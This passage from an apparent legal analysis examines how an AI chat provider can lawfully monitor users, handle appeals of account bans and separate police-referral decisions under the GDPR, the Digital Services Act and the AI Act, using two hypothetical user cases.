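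If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the provider to consult the data protection authority before the monitoring starts. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases. That is slow for a company that updates its classifiers every few days, so the assessment should define which changes are routine, such as a better spam filter, and which require a new review, such as a first attempt to infer users' intentions. Failing to carry out a required assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, even if the monitoring is otherwise lawful.

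### Appeals and a separate referral team

An appeal should go to an employee who did not make the original decision and who has the user's reply as well as the flagged messages. If the user wins, the provider should reopen the account and remove the flag from its score, because leaving the score unchanged would make another wrongful ban more likely. The provider should also check whether the classifier made the same mistake elsewhere.

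According to the EDPB's draft, the Digital Services Act's complaint procedure for online platforms does not replace users' rights under the GDPR. A provider can still use one form for both, as long as the employee handling it checks the user's rights under each law. The provider should also review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, because users who appeal may not be typical of those banned.

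The team that decides on referrals should receive a reviewed case with the relevant messages, not a list of users with high scores. This supports the provider's argument that its classifiers exist to prevent misuse and only occasionally lead to a police report. The separation does not help if the provider built a classifier mainly to supply that team with suspects.

Separation can also slow an urgent report, so the referral team needs someone on duty at night, and reviewers need a direct way to reach them. If the team rejects a reviewer's recommendation to call the police, it should record why, which would make a dispute like the one over the Tumbler Ridge shooting easier to resolve. A small provider may have only one suitable lawyer, but that lawyer can still make referral decisions separately from the people who tune the classifiers.

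### Cases B and D in the combined system

The controls matter most if courts interpret the law strictly. On the strictest reading, the crime-prediction ban covers private companies, losing an account always affects a user significantly, and a review that relies heavily on a score does not count as human involvement. On the most lenient reading, the ban does not cover a provider that monitors on its own initiative, losing an account significantly affects few users, and a reviewer may rely on an accurate score.

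In Case B, the combined system warns the freelancer after the third flag and asks for an explanation. If the flags continue, a reviewer reads the messages before seeing the score and decides whether to close the account. Even under the strict reading, a closure would not be solely automated, because the reviewer forms an independent view. The crime-prediction ban would not apply, because the provider relies on the requests for forged invoices and not on the freelancer's character.

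Some risk remains in Case B, because the reviewed file may be offence data and the scan may still process sensitive data without a valid Article 9 exception.

Under the lenient reading, software alone could have closed the freelancer's account, and the provider has used perhaps half an hour of staff time that the law did not require. That is a small amount of work to avoid a wrongful ban, particularly when the user pays for the service and depends on it for work.

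In Case D, the provider does not build the model that infers violence from mood and interests. The assistant can still respond to a user's distress within the chat and suggest a crisis line, but it does not turn the user's mood into a risk score. Under the strict reading, the provider then makes no prediction that the ban would cover. Under the lenient reading, the AI Act would allow the model, but the model would probably still fail the GDPR's legitimate interest test, so the provider gives up little that it could lawfully have done.

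This approach will miss an attacker who never writes about a plan. If the user in Case D later asks how to get a rifle past the entrance of a named school, the classifier flags that request and a reviewer reads it in context. The earlier messages about shootings may help the reviewer understand the request, but they would not have been enough on their own to flag the user.
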